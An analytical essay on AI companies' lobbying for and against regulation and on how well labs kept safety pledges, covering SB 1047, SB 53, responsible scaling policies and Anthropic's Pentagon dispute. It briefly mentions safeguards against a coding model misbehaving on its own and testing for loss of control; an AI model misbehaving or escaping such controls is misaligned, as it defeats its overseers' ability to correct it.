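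The approval requirement has since worked against Altria. In September 2026 its nicotine pouch and vape businesses sued the FDA for failing to decide on new products within the 180 days that the Act allows, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026). Slow approval keeps newcomers out of the cigarette market, which Altria leads, but it also keeps Altria's own new pouches and vapes from being sold. Later that month the FDA (2026) announced that it would review its approval rules, and mentioned the lawsuit. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reports that the agency had already loosened its treatment of such products by May, which could bring hundreds more of them to market.

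Philip Morris backed an actual bill and accepted terms it had fought eight years earlier, but few people would conclude that it was worried about smoking. A firm may support a strict law for almost any reason if it expects to do well under it.

### Microsoft and Washington State

Microsoft had been asking for laws on facial recognition since 2018, and it supported the bill that Washington, its home state, passed in March 2020. Its president, Brad Smith, praised the new law. The bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, worked at Microsoft while serving in the state senate. Many members of Washington's part-time legislature have other jobs, but few write the rules for their employer's products.

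The American Civil Liberties Union's Washington branch opposed it. The branch and other groups wanted a moratorium on government use of the technology, so that the people most likely to suffer from errors could help decide whether the police should have it at all.

The law instead lets state and local agencies use facial recognition if they announce their plans, publish a report on how they will use the system and hold public meetings. A trained person must review any decision with serious consequences for someone, such as a legal penalty. Police generally need a warrant to track a person or to identify people in real time, except in emergencies, and they may not arrest someone on the basis of a match alone. Companies that sell the software to agencies must let outsiders test its accuracy and whether it performs differently for different groups.

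These are real duties, and the last one falls on sellers such as Microsoft. But Microsoft could expect to comply with it more easily than a company whose software made more mistakes, and police departments that had hesitated to buy facial recognition might feel safer once a law set rules for its use. A moratorium would have prevented sales altogether.

Legislators were considering two approaches, and Microsoft backed the one that let it keep selling its product. This was consistent with its stated position, since it had never claimed to want a moratorium. The choice does not reveal the company's motive, because a firm worried about misuse and a firm that wanted to sell to the police under clear rules would both have made it.

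Microsoft's pledge three months later went further than the Washington law, which permits sales to the police. Either Microsoft had raised its standards since March, it had never considered the state law sufficient, or it thought June 2020 was a bad time to be seen selling to police.

### OpenAI

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules. Eight days later, in London, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, a broad law then in draft. Soon afterwards he said the company had no plans to leave.

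That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had already lobbied to soften the Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that a general-purpose system like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people might use it in high-risk ways. This mattered because the heaviest duties would fall on high-risk systems. The final Act did not automatically classify general-purpose models as high-risk. It gave their developers a separate and mostly lighter set of duties, with extra ones for the most capable models.

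OpenAI's two positions do not strictly contradict each other. One can support licences for systems far more powerful than GPT-3, as Altman did, and still think GPT-3 needed little regulation. But the strict rule he proposed was for future models, while the company resisted one that would have applied to the product it was selling.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have regulated AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier AI, and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom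 vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws and suggested that companies could work with the government voluntarily in return. California was by then considering SB 53, a narrower bill that mostly required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and it asked Governor Newsom to let firms meet the state's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. After he signed the bill, the company spoke politely about it.

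Anyone who opposed state rules on the grounds that federal ones would be better was in practice asking for no binding rules for the time being, since Congress had no comparable bill close to passing in either year. Still, complying with fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and a risk that crosses borders is a natural subject for national law.

### Anthropic

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. It objected to letting the state punish developers for inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new state agency to oversee them. It wanted developers to choose their own precautions and be held liable if those failed. The legislature made many of the changes. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

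Supporters of the original bill could fairly complain that Anthropic had weakened it and then only partly endorsed it. But the company had said what it would accept, and it became more favourable once it got much of that. A firm that simply wanted to block the bill would have had no reason to change its position.

Anthropic was more definite about SB 53, which it endorsed before the legislature voted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company also helped to pass the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. All three are transparency laws. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous, but not how the risks would appear or how to test for them. He thought that detailed rules written then might miss the real dangers and create pointless paperwork, whereas requiring companies to publish their safety procedures and test results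 would help legislators write better rules later.

Amodei now thinks transparency is insufficient. He wants independent testers to examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. His change of position fits what he had said about waiting for evidence, but Anthropic had also become much better able to afford the testing over the preceding two years.

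The transparency laws required little change from Anthropic, because it already published a safety framework. Its opposition to preemption is somewhat better evidence that it supported binding rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the measure in the New York Times as too blunt, although it would have freed Anthropic from those laws too. He wanted a federal transparency standard, and argued that without one the measure would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

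### Google, Meta and Elon Musk

Google opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Like OpenAI, it wanted one national approach instead of a patchwork.

Meta had a more specific objection to SB 1047. It releases models that anyone can download and alter, and it argued that developers would stop releasing such models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. That would have hurt Meta and the researchers who use its models. But the bill's supporters were worried about the harm other people could do with those models, which is what Meta did not want to be held responsible for.

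Neither company had asked for strict rules as insistently as OpenAI or Anthropic had, so their opposition is less informative. A firm is being consistent when it opposes a kind of law it has always said it dislikes.

Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have covered his own laboratory, xAI, and he called supporting it a tough decision. His support was consistent with his warnings about AI over more than a decade. The bill would also have bound OpenAI, which was well ahead of xAI and which Musk was suing at the time.

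### Money for elections

The disagreement moved into election campaigns in August 2025, when the political committee Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want a light national framework that would override state laws. Brockman and his wife gave it about $25 million that year. It matters that the money was theirs and not OpenAI's, but Brockman presumably has some idea of which policies would benefit the company.

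The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. One of OpenAI's leaders helped to pay for the campaign against him, although the company itself spoke favourably of the act when the governor approved it in December 2025, while repeating that it wanted a federal law.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. Amodei has since promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, starting with $20 million in California.

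Political spending costs a firm more than an essay does, but it shows only how much the firm cares about the outcome, not why. Philip Morris also spent heavily on its campaign. Where the money went is more informative. Donors to Leading the Future were funding an effort to have fewer binding rules, at least in the states, while Anthropic spent money to keep such rules possible.

### Research on the industry's influence

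People who follow AI policy closely seem to worry more about companies preventing rules than about companies using rules against competitors. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked interviewees what the companies wanted, showed them a list of ways to influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

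Most of the experts feared that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three experts doubted that this was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other thought that AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to want to protect a market, a reason that is now badly outdated.

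One former congressional staffer suggested a milder version of the charge, in which a large company asks for a law requiring what it already does. The company avoids new compliance costs, while its competitors have to catch up. This describes Anthropic and SB 53 rather well, although most of the competitors the law covers also had safety frameworks.

Companies usually influenced policy in undramatic ways, such as agenda-setting, which experts mentioned in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy, which they mentioned in 13. Agenda-setting means steering what policymakers discuss. A company might host workshops on the risks it wants them to consider, or publish a voluntary policy that becomes the starting point for a law. Two experts brought up Cédric O, a former French official who had been critical of the technology industry but, after co-founding the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision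 in the European AI Act that would have exempted the company.

Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies supporting regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But most of the experts they interviewed did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how often informed people's suspicions are correct, and these took place before the fight over SB 1047.

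*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and prefer to exploit existing rules. It still opposes a central AI regulator, partly because teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens would also try to influence it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed about the companies themselves, whose influence over regulation they describe as a growing threat to the rule of law.

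A more specific claim is that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using public comments to American federal agencies. They found 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, and kept the 2,664 substantial comments out of the 13,698 submitted. They then used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

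In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often either. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all such citations. Of those 38, ten were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups.

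This is decent evidence against the idea that business as a whole overwhelms regulators with research in public comments. It says less about frontier laboratories, because the 709 business comments came from companies of every kind. A citation count also doesn't show whether anyone read the citations, and Tran and colleagues could not measure their effect. Companies that can meet regulators privately may not need to cite research in public comments. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, and Tran and colleagues point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional hearings.

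Trade associations cited laws and government documents more than twice as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may divide the work, with the associations making the legal case. This matters for judging any single company, because it can support a bill under its own name while an association it helps fund argues against it. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

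### When opposing a bill is fair

A firm can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. Some critics of SB 1047 had no product to protect, including academics who feared it would harm open research. Its supporters included the eminent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If independent experts disagree about a bill, a firm's opposition to it is weak evidence of bad faith.

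A firm's claim that it supports regulation but objects to the particular bill becomes less convincing each time the firm makes it. Suppose a sincere firm would oppose 30% of workable bills because of honest doubts, and an insincere one would oppose 90%. Someone who starts out thinking a firm is equally likely to be sincere or insincere should think it 75% likely to be insincere after it opposes one bill, and about 99% after it opposes four in a row.

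That calculation treats the four decisions as independent, and they usually aren't. A firm that believes only the federal government should regulate AI will oppose every state bill for the same reason, so we learn hardly more from four refusals than from one. But if a firm gives a different reason each time, for example that the first bill came too early, the second was too vague, the third was too detailed and the fourth belonged in Congress, it probably objects to being regulated.

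A firm's response after winning an amendment is also informative. Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 after the legislature addressed its objections. It would count against a firm if it raised new objections after getting the changes it asked for, or if it never described a bill it would accept. It would also count against a firm if it regularly praised laws while its executives or trade associations funded campaigns against the people who write them.

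OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal preemption of state laws. It may truly prefer national rules, or it may be trying to avoid binding rules by always favoring action at another level of government. These positions don't show which, because both concerned state laws. Its response to a federal bill with binding duties would help show which, because the company could not defer to a higher level of government, except perhaps by calling for an international treaty.

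## How well AI laboratories have kept their safety pledges

Until 2026 the United States had almost no law in force on frontier AI, so the laboratories' own promises were the main limits on how they built and released it. They began making these promises in 2023, some to governments and others in their own policies. They mostly published what they had promised to publish, though often late. Several dropped or rewrote promises that might one day have slowed them down.

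### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it. The promises were to last until laws covered the same matters, but the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

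In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence the 16 companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

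The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has a decent reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, because the details could help thieves. Nvidia scored zero on protecting weights, but it almost certainly has some security. Some of the companies also built few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weights, so the need for secrecy cannot justify all the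 zeros.

The high scores need to be read as carefully as the low ones. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models passed automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them.

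The scores therefore measure how well companies could document good conduct, and are weak evidence of whether the commitments changed it. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

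### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to state which risks the company would treat as intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

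Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within days of the deadline in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI posted a draft and said it would finish within three months, but took six. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a review by an international group of experts, counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. This suggests that some companies acted sooner because of the deadline.

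Some signatories missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories that failed to publish one. These eight, which include all three Chinese companies as well as IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral, faced no consequences.

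A company could also meet the deadline with a poor framework. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported in February that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework on time.

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks' contents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. This is a severe test for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most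 companies could have done much better by copying one another.

Many frameworks were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept to them. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, because words such as "severe" had no measurable definition. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. They assessed only documents, so a company with a vague framework might still behave very carefully, but outsiders would have no way to know.

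### Models that arrived before their reports

The White House commitments included publishing a report on the safety tests and limitations of each significant new model when it was released. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without such a report. Google said the release was experimental and published a short report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August.

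OpenAI had the best defence, because the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, and GPT-4.1 was not even OpenAI's most capable model. Google's defence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, was weaker because people could already use the model, and any danger would have been present from the first day. Both companies relied on their own reading of a word that nobody had defined in advance, as happened with "police" and "general purpose" in the facial recognition pledges.

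Part of the purpose of a report is to let outsiders object before a release, or at least to make the company finish its tests by then. A report that is three weeks late does neither, even if it contains the same information.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This looked like an unusually good pledge because it committed a specific share of a scarce resource.

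The team never received anything close to that amount, six people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024). One of them said that OpenAI had never specified how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned, according to Quartz. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

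OpenAI gave no reason at the time and did not immediately respond when Quartz asked. It could argue that other teams also worked on safety and that four years had not passed. But if it had meant to deliver most of the computing power later, it would hardly have disbanded the team that was supposed to use it. The promise also became easier to keep every year, because OpenAI was acquiring far more computing power than it had in July 2023. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for not keeping it, unless chips were so scarce in the first year that giving up even a few per cent would have held back OpenAI's products.

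Wang and colleagues' rubric did not include this promise, which OpenAI had made to the public rather than to the White House. OpenAI could therefore rank first despite having broken the most measurable safety pledge of the period.

### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other laboratory's.

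The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model protect nobody if an equally dangerous model is freely available elsewhere. If terrorists can get the same help from a competitor, OpenAI's refusals mainly inconvenience biologists. The argument against it is that OpenAI would judge whether the conditions held when being strict could lose it money. One laboratory's use of such a clause can also prompt another's. Suppose one laboratory cuts its safeguards by a tenth because a rival has weaker ones, and a third then cites the first to justify its own cuts. Each change adds little to the total risk, but the industry ends up with much weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could happen.

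The advantage of an exit clause over a pledge that sounds absolute is that outsiders know the terms beforehand. OpenAI also promised to announce any use of the clause, so using it quietly would itself break a promise.

### Google and weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledge had no exit clause, but Google deleted the list in February 2025.

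Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the new principles in a joint post. They wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google replaced the list with general commitments to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

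Someone could sincerely change their mind about military work between 2018 and 2025, a period that included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But such a change of mind explains the end of the weapons ban much better than the end of the surveillance ban, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms. A company that intended to respect those norms could have kept that ban. The more sceptical explanation is that military contracts had become valuable and the employees who forced Google to make the pledge had lost much of their influence.

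As far as outsiders could tell, Google honoured the list for nearly seven years, though critics disputed some of its government contracts. It then openly withdrew the pledge, which was better than breaking it in secret but did little to help anyone who had relied on it.

### Anthropic and the pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. It grouped safeguards into levels, and if a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic had to meet the next level before going further. Under the first version, which PC Gamer quotes, this could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

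Anthropic followed the policy when it first became burdensome. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so without being certain that its model had reached the threshold for them. This is good evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic built.

Anthropic had also been loosening the details of its policy, and the unusually complete changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets outsiders follow the changes. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that frequent tests left too little time to improve them. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that those safeguards need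 not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Each reason is plausible, but making the change just as the standard took effect looks bad.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general commitment to pause. It gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for a single company to implement. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. In a statement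 reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic says it considered defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

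Anthropic's remaining pledge to pause development depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards, it promises to delay until its own safeguards match theirs. In the case people worry about most, where competitors are close behind and careless, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Even the first two commitments require evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

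This is roughly how a sincere laboratory would behave in the two-laboratory game, where slowing down is worthwhile only if the other laboratory does too, but a company that wanted to avoid ever having to slow down would write the same kind of policy. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, and it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to pause is only useful if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Competition and the difficulty of the later safeguards were foreseeable in 2023, so Anthropic either misjudged how much it could promise or promised more than it expected to deliver.

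The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances must give an almost complete version to outside reviewers, who may publish their criticisms. An outside party will check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These commitments make the company's actions more visible, but none requires it to stop its work.

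### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept another limit even though it knew this would be expensive. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

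In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its weaker scaling policy, he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept that term (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion). Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that the government may buy data about Americans without a warrant, that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with such data, and that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons alone.

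President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had ever received. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, and its contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled one of the designations unlawful. She wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make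 Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court probably would.

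Several facts weaken this episode as evidence of Anthropic's motives. The contract was small for a company that, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, had raised $141 billion by October. Common Dreams reported that the refusal won praise from the company's own employees and from critics of the administration, and such praise helps with hiring. The limits were also narrow. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, it supports lawful foreign intelligence and partly autonomous weapons, and Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day be vital. Google's abandoned pledge had ruled out much more. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in either use that Anthropic refused.

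If the spokesman was right, both sides were fighting over who decides, and Anthropic gave up its government business for a principle about contracts. That would still be odd for a purely commercial company. Anthropic also risked losing much more than the contract. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), the company's share prospectus warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection. Most importantly, Amodei listed the Pentagon's threats in the statement in which he refused, so Anthropic knew what it had been threatened with. It may not have known what it was giving up when it delayed its chatbot in 2022.

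The dispute is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic will give up business to keep some limits on how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence that the company would slow down developing its next model, since losing a customer does not make it lose its lead over competitors.

### Models held back

Laboratories have also given up revenue by keeping models from the public. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, chiefly because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those partners could use the model to repair their own products before attackers had a similar one. However, a limited release also suits a company short of computing power, because a very large model is expensive to run for millions of people. Outsiders do not know how many customers Anthropic could have served, so they cannot tell how much revenue it gave up.

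OpenAI's Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, is a less famous example. OpenAI showed it in March 2024, gave it to a few partners, and had not released it widely a year later because of the risk of fraud. This restraint lasted long after attention had faded, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But other companies were already selling voice-copying software, so the public gained little protection and OpenAI gave up only a modest market.

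OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 was also short, at two weeks, according to Fortune. It followed an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that is more than the Pentagon contract was worth. The case is mixed, though, because the refusal also fitted the company's campaign for export controls and kept its models from potential competitors.

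### What the law can now enforce

Since January 2026, it can be illegal in California for a large frontier developer to break its own safety framework. SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework, follow it, and release safety information about new models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, about the smallest to which the full duties apply.

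Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's ability to help with cyberattacks as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A court would have had to decide what the framework required before deciding whether OpenAI had complied.

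SB 53 also lets companies weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalises a company for ignoring a promise but not for withdrawing it. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company says this separation keeps the policy focused on the worst risks. It may also mean that California cannot enforce the promises people have paid most attention to.

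The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, and those that sign it must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Investigations usually take years, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use this power.

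Older laws against deception also apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers, including about its own policies. Facebook settled such a case over its privacy promises in 2012 by accepting an order to change its practices, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. The penalties in AI cases have been far smaller. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000, and in 2024 two investment firms paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Proving that a company overstated what its AI could do is easier than proving that a laboratory never meant to keep a safety promise.

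Selling shares also exposes a laboratory to lawsuits from investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic devotes about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admits that it may become worse at measuring whether its models are safe. Such warnings are partly a legal defence, because shareholders can hardly claim that a company hid a risk it disclosed. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts closely, thought Anthropic still played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

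Enforcing pledges may discourage companies from making specific ones. Judges tend to dismiss vague statements, such as that a company takes safety seriously, as mere advertising, while a specific promise, such as 20% of the computing power, is easier to enforce. Companies' lawyers know this and will prefer "may consider" to "will".

### Which promises lasted

The table compares seven of these promises. They are too few, and too different from one another, to prove what makes a pledge last.

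| Promise | Precise? | Deadline | Could outsiders check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Fairly | February 2025 | Yes | 12 of 20 companies had done so by the end of 2025 |
| Protect model weights (White House) | No | None | Hardly | 5 of 16 companies published adequate evidence of any part |
| Give alignment 20% of computing power (OpenAI) | A number, but no way to count it | Four years | No | Not kept, according to people familiar with the team |
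| Avoid weapons and abusive surveillance (Google) | Fairly | None | Partly | Withdrawn after nearly seven years |
| Add safeguards against biological weapons (Anthropic) | Fairly | When a model might be dangerous | Partly | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Partly | None | Partly | Withdrawn before it applied |
| Refuse two military uses (Anthropic) | Yes | None | Yes, by the customer | Kept at considerable cost |

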